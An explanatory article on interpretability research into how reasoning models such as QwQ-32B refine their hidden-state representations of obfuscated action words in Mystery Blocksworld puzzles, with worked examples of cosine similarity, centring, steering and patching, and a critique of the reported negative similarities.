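# How the internal representations of reasoning models change over long chains of thought, and whether the changes help solve problems

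## What is a hidden-state representation, and when does a model use it?

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. The text of this chain, called a reasoning trace, can be tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) long. For every token, the model computes vectors, long lists of numbers on which its predictions depend. The same word, such as "attack", gets different vectors near the start of a trace than near the end. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, have begun to investigate what these changes mean and whether they help the model solve problems.

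The central study, *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026), tracked QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, as it worked on Mystery Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle in which unrelated words replace the usual names for moves and facts. The study reported that the model's vectors for those words converge on encodings of each word's role in the puzzle, whatever the word is, and that this improves problem solving. To judge either result, readers need to know what the vectors are, how researchers compare them, and what would count as a model using one.

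### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens. A common word is often a single token, while "attack" in the puzzle can be split into two, "att" and "ack". The model then looks up a starting vector for each token. This vector contains no information about the surrounding text, so "bank" starts with the same vector in a sentence about loans as in one about fishing.

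The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update and adds it on. Leaving out some detail from the notation of *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), the vector after layer $\ell$ is

$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(0)} + \Delta^{(1)} + \dots + \Delta^{(\ell)},$$

where $h^{(0)}$ is the starting vector and each $\Delta$ is one layer's update. A hidden state is the vector at one layer for one token position. There are a lot of them. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a fairly small model that Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) studied in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, has 28 layers and vectors of 3,584 numbers, so a text of 10,000 tokens produces 280,000 hidden states.

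Each layer's update has two sources. One is a small network that processes every position separately. The other is attention, which brings in information from elsewhere in the text. For the current position, attention computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, with the weights summing to one, and takes the weighted average of vectors derived from the hidden states there. Later positions contribute nothing. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, illustrate the effect with "bank": if "water", "mud" and "fish" occur nearby, attention supplies what the model needs to settle on a riverbank over a financial institution. (In the models at issue here, those cues have to come before "bank".)

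Researchers usually call hidden states a representation of some property of the text when the states vary with that property. The term is loose, and much of the difficulty in this field comes from how much people infer from it.

### What refinement means

To write a trace, the model turns the last layer's hidden state at the last position into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. Each new token gets its own hidden states, one per layer. The hidden states of earlier tokens don't change, because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) shows this for a single attention head, where a new token adds a row to the computation and leaves the rest unchanged. In practice, the software caches the quantities that attention needs from past positions and reuses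 them at every step, as *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) explains.

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a person who has to solve a problem on a whiteboard while losing all memory every ten seconds. In each interval the person can read the board and add one word. The paper points out that the cache contains only what the model would recompute, identically, from the tokens, so it is not a private memory that would spoil the comparison.

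In representational refinement, the hidden states of a word's later occurrences shift toward the word's role in the problem as the trace grows. Suppose "attack" stands for picking up a block, and occurs at token 300 and again at token 7,000. By the second occurrence the model has written another 6,700 tokens, perhaps including notes on when the attack move is legal and what it does. Attention can draw on all of them, so the second "attack" gets a different vector. The model's weights, the numbers learned in training, stay the same throughout the trace, and the model does not go back and revise hidden states it has already computed.

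The last part of the definition, that the vectors move toward the word's role, matters most because it has to be tested empirically. Attention makes it almost certain that a later occurrence of a word gets a different vector, even in a trace full of nonsense.

### Comparing vectors

The usual measure of whether two vectors point the same way is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

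$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The result ranges from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (a right angle) to 1 (the same direction).

In a simplified example with two-entry vectors, $(3,4)$ represents the role "pick up a block". An early occurrence of "attack" has the vector $(4,-3)$. The products of matching entries sum to $12 - 12 = 0$, so its similarity to the role is 0. A later occurrence has the vector $(4,3)$. The products sum to $12 + 12 = 24$ and both vectors have length 5, so the similarity is $24/(5 \times 5) = 0.96$. Doubling the later vector to $(8,6)$ would leave the similarity at 0.96, because similarity depends only on direction.

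Two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity typically within a few hundredths of zero. If hidden states were random, a similarity of 0.3 would be very unlikely to occur by chance. But hidden states have structure, and two of them may be similar merely because both belong to verbs, or to the same kind of text. A similarity figure therefore needs a comparison figure, such as the similarity between the hidden states of words with different roles.

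To visualize hidden-state vectors, researchers use principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Plotting the vectors along the first two directions makes clusters easy to see but hides variation along the others.

### Steering, patching and their controls

None of these measurements touches the model's computation. To find out whether a hidden state matters, researchers change it and watch what follows.

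Steering means adding a chosen vector to a model's hidden states, or subtracting it, while the model runs. The vector often comes from averaging hidden states over many examples of a task or behaviour. Beckmann and Queloz describe how researchers found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and set its activation to ten times its normal maximum. The model then said it was the bridge when asked about its physical form.

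Patching means replacing a model's hidden states with others that researchers construct or take from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a simple example. Researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its internal states. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrite some of the states with the saved ones, and check whether the prediction moves from "Rome" toward "Paris". The prompts differ only in the landmark, so a shift shows that the copied states carry information about the landmark.

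Copying states from a run that works into a run that fails tests whether those states are enough to restore the behaviour. Copying states from the failing run into the working one tests whether the behaviour depends on the states that were replaced. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. For example, if two parts of a model can each produce the behaviour alone, repairing either one is enough to restore it, but breaking only one has no effect.

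On a long trace, an edit to a hidden state can have lasting effects because later tokens attend to the edited position. But the edit is lost if the software discards the cache and recomputes it from the text, which restores the original hidden states. Kharlapenko and colleagues had to watch for this when they steered QwQ-32B.

If inserting a vector changes a model's output, the change is not by itself evidence of what the vector contains. Similarly, a teacher might give each pupil a page of notes on that pupil's weak points and then see the class's marks go up. The advice may have helped, but so might any page of revision notes, or fifteen minutes of sitting quietly with a sheet of paper. The teacher could find out by giving some pupils a page of gibberish and others a page written for someone else.

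Interpretability researchers use similar controls. In a random control, they insert a random vector, normally scaled to the same length as the real one, to see what any disturbance of that size does. In a shuffled control, they use the real vectors but assign them to the wrong items, so that "pick up" might receive the vector for "stack". The shuffled control is usually harder to beat because its vectors resemble what the model normally computes, except that they are matched to the wrong items.

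An experiment by Shih and colleagues shows how much the choice of control can matter. They gave two models prompts whose worked examples had scrambled answers, and added a steering vector meant to restore the intended task. They scored the effect on a scale where 1 is the gain from patching in the correct run's hidden states at all the remaining layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, where the task was to translate English into Spanish, the intended vector scored 0.82, an equally long vector built for a different task scored −0.03, and a random one scored −0.32. In Qwen2.5-7B, where the task was to change present-tense verbs to the past tense, the intended vector scored 0.54, the vector for a different task 0.67, and the random one 0.18. The intended vector's effect in Qwen was therefore not specific to the past tense, which a comparison with the random vector alone would not have shown.

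### Three grades of evidence

Results about hidden states come in three strengths, and it is easy to describe a result as stronger or weaker than it is. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues checked 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than their methods supported (*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, 2026).

The weakest claim about a hidden state is that information can be read from it. Researchers typically show this by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from the vector, and testing it on new examples. A good score doesn't show that the model uses the information, since some other property in an earlier layer may affect both the hidden state and the output. Similarly, a laptop's owner can tell how hard the processor is working from the noise of the fan, even though no program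 on the laptop uses the noise.

A representation is inert when its information can be read from the hidden states but plays no causal part in the model's response. The term comes from Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), who found in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* that models often fail to use new word meanings that their hidden states encode. They define inertness relative to a particular context, so a model may use a representation in one task but not in another.

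The next kind of evidence is that changing the state changes the output. With suitable controls, this shows that later computation responds to the vector. Joshi and colleagues call such a vector a control handle, and warn against concluding that the model represents the concept the vector is named after. The vector may mix several concepts, or it may change the output through a shortcut that the model does not normally use.

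In the strongest grade of use, later computation uses the hidden state as a representation of what it stands for. To test this, Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a series of moves through a system of eight states, writing down the current state after each move. Each state included a bit that depended on the order of the moves. At the token for the current bit, the researchers edited the hidden state to encode the opposite value and left the written token unchanged. If the model uses the hidden state as a record of its current position, its next answer should be the result of applying the next move to the edited position. On trials where the edited and original positions lead to different answers, the model gave the predicted answer 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When the researchers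 kept the edit but swapped the next move, the answer tended to change to match the new move, which would not happen if the edit merely pushed the model toward a particular answer.

The same experiment also shows that a probe can read information in a hidden state even when that information doesn't affect the model's next answer. The researchers ran it on the original model and on a version they had trained only on final answers. In both, a probe could read the bit at that token perfectly, because the bit was the token itself, but the models' next answers matched the edited value no more often than chance.

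For refinement, the weakest grade of evidence would be that late occurrences of "attack" have vectors close to those of other words for picking up a block. The middle grade would be that inserting such a vector early in a trace raises accuracy more than the controls do. The strongest would be that, when researchers give "attack" the refined vector for stacking, the model then treats attack as a stacking move, with the same conditions and effects. Accuracy alone cannot show this, because a model can fail or solve a puzzle for many reasons.

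### Three claims about refinement

Three separate claims are easy to confuse: that the representations change, that the change contributes to accuracy, and that it explains why reasoning models outperform others.

Comparing vectors can show that the representations change, and even that they shift toward representing a word's role. But the model might not use those vectors, so showing that the change contributes to accuracy requires interventions with good controls.

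Explaining the advantage of reasoning models also requires comparing models. Refinement might help every language model that reads a long enough trace, including the base model, which is the pretrained model that developers turned into the reasoning model. The advantage would then have to come from something else, such as the reasoning model's ability to write a useful trace. Kharlapenko and colleagues make all three claims, but they are most careful about the advantage of reasoning models, which they write "may stem in part" from how these models build representations during extended reasoning.

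## Why test this on puzzles with replaced words?

To study how a model infers a word's role from context, researchers need words whose ordinary meanings don't reveal that role. "Stack" would be a poor choice because the model's training data already includes many descriptions of stacking.

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a collection of planning problems for testing language models, offers a way around this. It includes both Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld, which is the same puzzle with different words.

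### The rules of Blocksworld

Blocksworld is a puzzle with some blocks, a table and one hand. Planning researchers describe a state by listing the facts that are true in it, and call each kind of fact a predicate. Blocksworld has five predicates: a block is on the table, a block is on another block, a block is clear (nothing is on it and the hand isn't holding it), the hand is holding a block, and the hand is empty.

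Four actions change these facts. Each has preconditions, which must be true before the action is legal, and effects, which are the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. If $s$ is the set of facts true at some moment, action $a$ is legal when $\mathrm{pre}(a) \subseteq s$, and it produces the new state

$$s' = (s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a).$$

In words, cross out the facts that the action makes false, then write in the ones it makes true.

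| Action | Mystery name | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pick up X | attack X | X clear, X on table, hand empty | holding X | X clear, X on table, hand empty |
| put down X | succumb X | holding X | X clear, X on table, hand empty | holding X |
| stack X on Y | overcome X from Y | holding X, Y clear | X on Y, X clear, hand empty | holding X, Y clear |
| unstack X from Y | feast X from Y | X on Y, X clear, hand empty | holding X, Y clear | X on Y, X clear, hand empty |

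A plan is a sequence of legal actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. A simple program can check a plan step by step, so scoring a model's answer takes no human judgment.

### One puzzle in two vocabularies

Kharlapenko and colleagues used prompts that contain a solved example with three blocks. Block C starts on block A, while A and B are on the table. The goal is to have A on C and B on A.

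This puzzle is easy when it is written in plain words. The hand can't pick up A while C is on top of it, so it unstacks C from A and puts C down. Now all three blocks are on the table and clear. The hand picks up A and stacks it on C, then picks up B and stacks it on A.

In the Mystery version, "province" means clear, "planet" means on the table, "harmony" means the hand is empty, "pain" means holding, and "craves" means on. (An appendix to the paper swaps the last two, but the rules in the prompt only work with these meanings.) At the start, C craves A, A and B are planet, B and C are province, and there is harmony. The goal is that A craves C and B craves A.

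A solver without the translation has to reason from the rules. Only overcome creates craving, so the plan must include overcoming A from C, which requires pain A and province C. Attacking A would create pain A, but it requires province A, which is missing. Feasting C from A creates province A but removes harmony, which succumbing C restores. The full plan is to feast C from A, succumb C, attack A, overcome A from C, attack B, and overcome B from A. These are the same six moves as before. Small words like "from" don't help either, because overcoming A "from" C puts A on top of C.

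### What the replacement isolates

The usual names connect a puzzle to knowledge that a model already has from training. Valmeekam and colleagues wanted to know whether models plan from the stated rules or from this knowledge. A conventional planning program treats names as labels, so it treats the original puzzle and the one with replaced words as identical. If a language model does worse on one version, its performance depends on the words.

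Replaced words also help research on hidden states, because researchers can invent as many namings (complete sets of replacement words) as they like. Kharlapenko and colleagues wrote 14 in addition to the original, and later five more. Picking up a block is "illuminate" in one, "swim" in another and "plant" in a third. These words have little in common except their role in the puzzle, so if their vectors become similar, the shared role is the obvious explanation.

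Replacing the words in the Mystery version removes helpful meanings, but it may also add misleading ones, since "attack" has associations of its own. The prompts also differ in format. The plain prompt explains the rules in everyday sentences about a hand and blocks, while the Mystery prompt lists what must be true before each action and what the action changes. This difference could explain part of any drop in accuracy between them.

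*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) kept the format fixed and replaced a growing share of the action and predicate names in 40 Blocksworld puzzles, written in a formal planning language, with meaningless tokens. Qwen2.5-72B, which is not a reasoning model, solved 67.5% of the puzzles with the original names, 47.5% with half the names replaced and 40% with all of them replaced. The shortest solution to each puzzle stayed the same, so the difficulty of the search can't explain the drop. The model never refused to answer, but it produced more malformed and illegal moves.

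The size of this effect is uncertain. The sample was small (forty puzzles), and accuracy was slightly lower with three quarters of the names replaced (37.5%) than with all of them replaced. In a separate test with different puzzles for each version, the same model solved 30% of the plain Blocksworld puzzles and 35% of the Mystery Blocksworld puzzles. Debnath and colleagues had no explanation for this reversal.

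### How far accuracy fell

Before reasoning models, language models could solve almost no Mystery Blocksworld puzzles. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, reported that no ordinary model reached 5% on 600 Mystery puzzles of three to five blocks. Llama 3.1 405B, the best ordinary model on the plain versions, solved 62.6% of them. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview solved 97.8% of the plain versions and 52.8% of the Mystery versions.

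They also gave GPT-4 the translation of the Mystery words back into Blocksworld. Its accuracy rose only to 10%, compared with about 34% on the plain puzzles. Having the meanings in the prompt was evidently not enough for GPT-4 to plan with them.

Kharlapenko and colleagues tested eight models on 300 four-block puzzles, in plain words and in the original Mystery naming. Four of the results are below, with the average number of tokens the models wrote.

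| Model | Type | Plain accuracy | Mystery accuracy | Plain tokens | Mystery tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | reasoning | 96% | 35% | 3,633 | 16,186 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | reasoning | 81% | 8% | 2,387 | 8,500 |
| GPT-4.1 | non-reasoning | 92% | 18% | 556 | 3,837 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | non-reasoning | 38% | 0% | 353 | 1,479 |

QwQ-32B scored much higher than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model of the same size and family. But reasoning models did not always score higher. GPT-4.1 solved more than twice as many Mystery puzzles as R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek trained on the reasoning traces of a larger model. The models also differ in size and training data, so we can't tell from the table how much training for long reasoning contributes.

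QwQ-32B's score of 35% leaves room for an intervention to raise or lower it, whereas a score of 96% could hardly rise and a score of 0% could not fall. The long traces also give representations time to change. Their length may explain some of the failures, since the researchers capped sequences at 24,576 tokens and the average Mystery trace used about two thirds of that.

### Why are some namings harder than others?

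QwQ-32B's accuracy on puzzles with exactly the same structure ranged from 5% to 48% depending on the replacement words, excluding one set made of random strings.

| Pick up | Put down | Stack | Unstack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whisper | banish | entangle | unmask | 48% |
| illuminate | silence | distill | divest | 47% |
| summon | dismiss | fold | unravel | 34% |
| flixate | grample | chonder | sprill | 29% |
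| chop | serve | season | taste | 27% |
| construct | demolish | reinforce | collapse | 25% |
| prosecute | acquit | testify | appeal | 14% |
| harvest | ignite | carve | suspend | 11% |
| release | grasp | separate | combine | 7% |
| plant | harvest | nurture | prune | 5% |
| open | close | connect | disconnect | 5% |

(The original naming, with "attack" and "feast", scored 33% in this comparison, slightly below the 35% above.)

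Kharlapenko and colleagues think that coherent replacement words make abstraction harder for the model because the words already form a story of their own. Planting, harvesting, nurturing and pruning, for example, suggest a garden. Unrelated words such as "illuminate" and "distill" don't form a competing story. The gardening and courtroom namings fit this explanation, as do the two at the top.

Several other namings don't fit this explanation. The cooking naming is at least as coherent as the courtroom one, because even some of its predicates are cooking words ("simmering" for holding, "marinated" for on), but it scored 27%, slightly above the average of about 25% for the earlier namings. The construction naming was also about average. "Harvest, ignite, carve, suspend" has no evident theme and scored only 11%. If rival meanings were the whole problem, the invented words "flixate" and "grample"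 should have been near the top, but they scored 29%.

The researchers also suggest that pairs of opposites, such as "open" and "close", make a naming hard. But "summon" and "dismiss" are opposites too, and that naming scored 34%. The 5% score for "open, close, connect, disconnect" is especially odd because "connect" is a reasonable word for stacking and "disconnect" for unstacking.

When "release" stands for picking up and "grasp" for putting down, the difficulty may come more from contradiction than from coherence, because each word ordinarily means roughly the opposite of the action it names. The model has to override that ordinary meaning at every step, and one lapse can ruin a plan.

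Other models are also sensitive to the choice of words. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, optimized names to make planners fail. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on Blocksworld was 89% with the original names, 56% with random English words and 33% with the optimized ones. Yet when the researchers asked the model directly what the misleading names stood for, it could usually work out most of them. Like GPT-4 with the translation, it could fail to plan with words even when it could tell what they meant.

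So the coherence interpretation is a plausible guess about some of the namings. Kharlapenko and colleagues described each naming in a few words but did not measure its coherence. The five extra namings they wrote to check the idea gave mixed results.

### When the model recognizes the puzzle

Naming 3 uses random strings, such as "tltezi" for picking up and "jchntg" for putting down. QwQ-32B solved 65% of these puzzles, far more than with any other naming. It used only about 2,000 tokens, fewer than on the plain puzzles.

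The reason is visible in the traces, where the model wrote that the puzzle was Blocksworld, matched each string to an ordinary action and carried on from there. The researchers infer that some version of Mystery Blocksworld was in the model's training data. They excluded naming 3 from their analysis of representations because a model that recalls the rules doesn't need to work out the meanings from the text.

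Recognition explains this result better than the absence of misleading meanings does. The invented words had no ordinary meanings either, yet QwQ-32B solved less than half as many of those puzzles. Random strings are also not easier for every model. Valmeekam and colleagues had found that o1-preview solved 52.8% of puzzles with the original Mystery naming and 37.3% with random strings, although they had also changed the prompt format.

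Kharlapenko and colleagues saw no sign in the traces for the other namings that the model recognized Blocksworld. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model could draw on its familiarity with the puzzle without naming it in the trace.

### Where obfuscated planning stands now

Reasoning models can now score much higher than QwQ-32B's 35%. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, Ishay and Lee (2026) tested models on 100 problems from the original Mystery Blocksworld. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84%, o4-mini 81% and an updated DeepSeek-R1 80%, while DeepSeek V3, a non-reasoning model, scored 10%. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote programs for a symbolic solver and revised them using the solver's output, the combination scored 98%.

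Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set much harder problems in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. PlanBench's Blocksworld puzzles have at most five blocks and take at most 16 steps, while theirs have up to 477 blocks, and some plans exceed 1,000 steps. They generated 360 new tasks from eight kinds of puzzle and tested each both with its normal names and with random strings in their place.

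In results they added in 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the standard tasks and 231 of the obfuscated ones, while the best conventional planner in the comparison solved 234 of each. GPT-5 dropped from 205 to 152, DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93, and GPT-4.1 from 20 to 0. Obfuscation still lowered the models' scores, but the drop had become small for the strongest model they tested. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote many more reasoning tokens on the obfuscated tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536.

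Part of this success could again come from recognizing the puzzles. In its traces, Gemini consistently identified four of the eight kinds of puzzle from their structure, including Blocksworld, and never identified the other four. But recognition doesn't seem to have made much difference to the totals. On the kinds it identified, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 104 standard tasks and 97 obfuscated ones. On the other four, it solved 141 standard tasks and 134 obfuscated ones, so the drop was seven tasks in both groups.

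Gemini 3.1 Pro can therefore plan with meaningless names in puzzles it shows no sign of recognizing. Outside researchers cannot check whether its hidden states change during reasoning as QwQ-32B's do, because Google has not released the model's weights.

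## How do the representations change, and do they become abstract?

QwQ-32B's weights are public, so researchers can record every hidden state it computes while it works on a puzzle. A trace mentions "attack" many times, about different blocks and in different kinds of sentence, and each mention has its own hidden states. Kharlapenko and colleagues reduced these to one vector per action for each naming, layer and stage of the trace. They argue for abstraction by comparing these vectors, so their argument depends on how they computed them.

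### From many hidden states to one vector

They start with a batch of traces in one naming. At a chosen point $T$, say 4,000 tokens in, they take the window of tokens just before $T$ and find every mention of the action. For "attack", a mention consists of the tokens "att" and "ack", plus the one token before them. They average the hidden states within each mention, then average over all the mentions in the batch:

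$$r_a^{N,L,T} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\left(\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{i \in s} h_i^L\right)$$

Here $a$ is the action, $N$ the naming and $L$ the layer. $S$ is the set of mentions, $s$ is the set of token positions in one mention, and $h_i^L$ is the hidden state at position $i$. The result is the in-naming representation of the action. They compute these representations every 200 tokens for both actions and predicates.

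The extra token matters because it has a third of the weight in a mention of "attack", and half in a mention of any single-token name. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) also included the preceding token when averaging hidden states over behaviours such as backtracking, to capture the point at which the model moves into the behaviour. In a list of moves, the token before "attack" is where the model predicts that "attack" comes next. So an in-naming representation mixes the model's encoding of a word it has written with its prediction of a word it is about to write.

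The window size is unclear because the main text gives 100 tokens and the appendix gives 200. With a measurement every 200 tokens, a 200-token window covers the whole trace, while a 100-token window skips half of it. According to the appendix, 200 tokens were enough to catch at least ten mentions of an action across a batch of 40 traces, which is not many to average over.

The next step is centring, which Kharlapenko and colleagues took from Venhoff and colleagues. They subtract the mean over all the actions in the naming:

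$$\tilde r_a^{N,L,T} = r_a^{N,L,T} - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a' \in A} r_{a'}^{N,L,T}$$

$A$ is the set of four actions or, for predicates, the set of five predicates. Without this step, similarity scores would mostly measure what all the vectors have in common. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) centres its vectors before every comparison for this reason. It cites earlier findings that a few dimensions dominate similarity scores but contribute little to a model's behaviour.

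Finally, they average each action's centred vectors over all the namings:

$$\bar r_a^{L,T} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal N|}\sum_{N \in \mathcal N} \tilde r_a^{N,L,T}$$

This is the cross-naming representation, which is meant to cancel out whatever is specific to the words "attack", "illuminate" or "swim" and leave what the model associates with picking up a block. $\mathcal N$ contains 14 namings because the researchers left out the one whose random strings led the model to recognize Blocksworld.

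### The same steps with small numbers

Suppose hidden states had only two entries, and the window contained two mentions of "attack". In the first mention, "att", "ack" and the token before them have the hidden states $(12,6)$, $(15,8)$ and $(9,4)$, which average to $(12,6)$. The second mention averages to $(14,6)$. The in-naming representation of "attack" is the average of the two mentions, $(13,6)$.

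The table below carries this through for two namings. (The numbers are invented.)

| Role | Naming 1 | Centred | Naming 2 | Centred | Cross-naming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pick up | attack (13, 6) | (3, 1) | illuminate (5, 9) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| put down | succumb (11, 4) | (1, −1) | silence (7, 7) | (3, −1) | (2, −1) |
| stack | overcome (7, 4) | (−3, −1) | distill (3, 7) | (−1, −1) | (−2, −1) |
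| unstack | feast (9, 6) | (−1, 1) | divest (1, 9) | (−3, 1) | (−2, 1) |

Before centring, "attack" and "overcome" have a cosine similarity above 0.99, even though they name different moves. "Attack" is also closer to "silence" (0.94) than to "illuminate" (0.81), which has the same role as "attack". This happens because the vectors within each naming share a large common part, $(10,5)$ in naming 1 and $(4,8)$ in naming 2.

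After centring, "attack" becomes most similar to its matching action, "illuminate", with a similarity of 0.89. Its similarity is 0.80 to "silence", −0.80 to "divest" and −0.89 to "distill".

### What happened in QwQ-32B

Kharlapenko and colleagues first used the original Mystery naming as a reference. They extracted its action vectors at 2,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 10,000 tokens and compared each set with the other namings' vectors at every stage of their traces. Except with the 2,000-token reference, the similarity between matching actions rose substantially as the traces grew and levelled off at around 7,000 tokens. Matching actions were always more similar than mismatched ones.

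If "attack" had the same vector at 2,000 tokens as at 7,000, both references should have given the same curve. They didn't, so the other namings evidently move toward something that the original naming's vectors don't yet resemble early on.

They then compared each naming's vectors with the cross-naming representations from 7,000 tokens. The matched similarity again rose and levelled off near 7,000 tokens, this time for predicates as well as actions.

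These measurements come from layer 40. The researchers chose it by plotting the action vectors at 7,000 tokens along their two main directions of variation, layer by layer. The vectors did not group by role at layer 10, but clear separation appeared at around layers 20 to 30. The groups were stable by layer 40, where "attack" sat near "illuminate" and away from "feast". An analysis at layer 30 gave similar results.

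That pattern makes sense if early layers mainly represent the word itself and later layers add what the context implies about it. It also means that the model has no single representation of "attack" at a given point in the trace, since the same mention can look like an ordinary word at layer 10 and like a member of the picking-up group at layer 40.

Some of the rise in similarity could come from averaging over more mentions. Noise lowers every similarity, and averaging over more mentions reduces it. Suppose the part that matching actions share has a squared length of 1, and the noise in a single mention has a squared length of 10. The expected similarity between matching actions is then about $1/(1+10/10) = 0.5$ with ten mentions per window and about $1/(1+10/40) = 0.8$ with forty, even though the underlying vectors are the same. A model may well name actions more often when it is building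 plans than when it is still comparing the start with the goal. Kharlapenko and colleagues give the minimum number of mentions but not how the number changes over the trace, so the size of this effect is hard to judge. Using the same number of mentions at every stage would remove it.

### What the model is writing meanwhile

Kharlapenko and colleagues also read through traces from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek models and found a recurring order. The model first compares the initial state with the goal to find the facts that have to change. It then alternates between working backwards from the goal, looking for actions that would make those facts true, and trying out actions to see where they lead. These two stages take up roughly the first half of a trace. The model then assembles sequences of actions, rebuilding them when an action is illegal, and finally verifies the plan.

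QwQ-32B's Mystery traces averaged about 16,000 tokens, so the levelling-off at 7,000 tokens comes near the end of the exploratory half. The researchers note that this is typically when the model switches from examining single actions to chaining them together.

One natural interpretation is that the model spends the first half working out what the words do, and that its vectors settle once it has done so. But the coincidence could also have a less interesting explanation: the model's sentences change when it switches from examining actions to chaining them. Early on, "attack" might occur in "Attack requires province, planet and harmony", and later in "attack A, then overcome A from C". If hidden states reflect the kind of sentence a word is in, they will change when the kind of sentence changes, and stop changing once the model is consistently writing plans.

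We can't tell these explanations apart from the timing. The phases were identified by reading traces, and there is no published measure of when each trace switched phases. The similarity curves average over many traces, which presumably switched at different points. If researchers marked the switch in each trace and aligned the traces there, they could see whether the vectors move before the model starts writing plans or only once it does. The plots also end well before the average trace does, so they don't show whether the vectors stay where they are during verification.

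### Why the negative similarities add nothing

Kharlapenko and colleagues also emphasized that, as the traces grew, the similarity between an action and the cross-naming representations of the other actions became increasingly negative. They took this to show that the model "actively differentiates between action types" while it develops a shared encoding for equivalent ones.

The trend follows from centring. Subtracting the mean makes the four centred vectors in each naming sum to zero, so their averages over namings, $\bar r_1, \dots, \bar r_4$, also sum to zero. For any vector $x$, then,

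$$x \cdot \bar r_1 + x \cdot \bar r_2 + x \cdot \bar r_3 + x \cdot \bar r_4 = 0.$$

If the four reference vectors have the same length, dividing by the lengths turns each term into a cosine similarity, and the four similarities must also sum to zero. So when the matched similarity is $m$, the other three average $-m/3$. If $m$ rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the mismatched average must fall from −0.1 to −0.2. For the five predicates, the mismatched average is $-m/4$. If the lengths differ, the similarities for longer vectors get more weight. The weighted sum is still zero, but the mismatched average can differ from these values.

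So the falling curve is the rising curve multiplied by −1/3, and it adds no further evidence. The rising curve is still valid, since a positive matched similarity means that actions differ from their naming's mean in a consistent way.

Brain-imaging researchers ran into the same problem years earlier. In *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses*, Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues (2013) simulated a brain region's responses to faces and houses in two sets of scans. They made the face patterns correlate at 0.7 across the two sets and all other pairs at 0.3, so only faces had a consistent pattern of their own. Subtracting the mean made faces and houses look equally consistent across the sets and made the correlation between faces and houses negative, though neither was true of the original data.

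The four actions could show the same spurious consistency as the houses. Suppose the model encoded only "attack" and its counterparts consistently, and encoded nothing distinctive about the other three actions. Subtracting the mean would leave some of the "attack" direction, with its sign reversed, in each of the other three, so they would also match their counterparts in other namings. The average similarity over all four actions could then be high because of "attack" alone. The grouping by role in the layer plots is evidence against a case this extreme, but a full grid of similarities, with each action compared with all four, would be more convincing than two averaged lines.

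Garrido and colleagues recommend skipping the subtraction where possible, but say it may be needed when all the conditions share a very strong common pattern. Hidden states probably share such a pattern. They also point out that after subtraction, researchers can still test whether two conditions can be told apart by checking whether matched similarities exceed mismatched ones. However, researchers can't take a negative value as evidence that the model pushes the representations of two actions apart.

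### A value that doesn't fit

The earlier comparison, which used the original naming as the reference, has the opposite problem. Its mismatched similarity was about +0.2, which Kharlapenko and colleagues call relatively high. They attribute it to the two stacking moves, whose vectors are more similar to each other than to those of the other two actions.

That can't be the reason if the vectors are centred as the formula describes, because when two actions in a centred set move closer together, the others have to move away. In the cross-naming column of the worked example, stack and unstack have a similarity of 0.6, but stack's similarity to put down is −0.6 and to pick up is −1, so its mismatched average is still −1/3.

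Unequal vector lengths do little to resolve this problem. With four centred actions in each naming, the average mismatched similarity cannot exceed $(1-m)/3$, where $m$ is the average matched similarity. If the four centred vectors of a naming are scaled to length 1, their sum has a length of at most 2. The sixteen similarities between two namings therefore add up to at most 4, and the matched ones contribute $4m$. A mismatched average of +0.2 requires a matched average of 0.4 or less and very uneven lengths.

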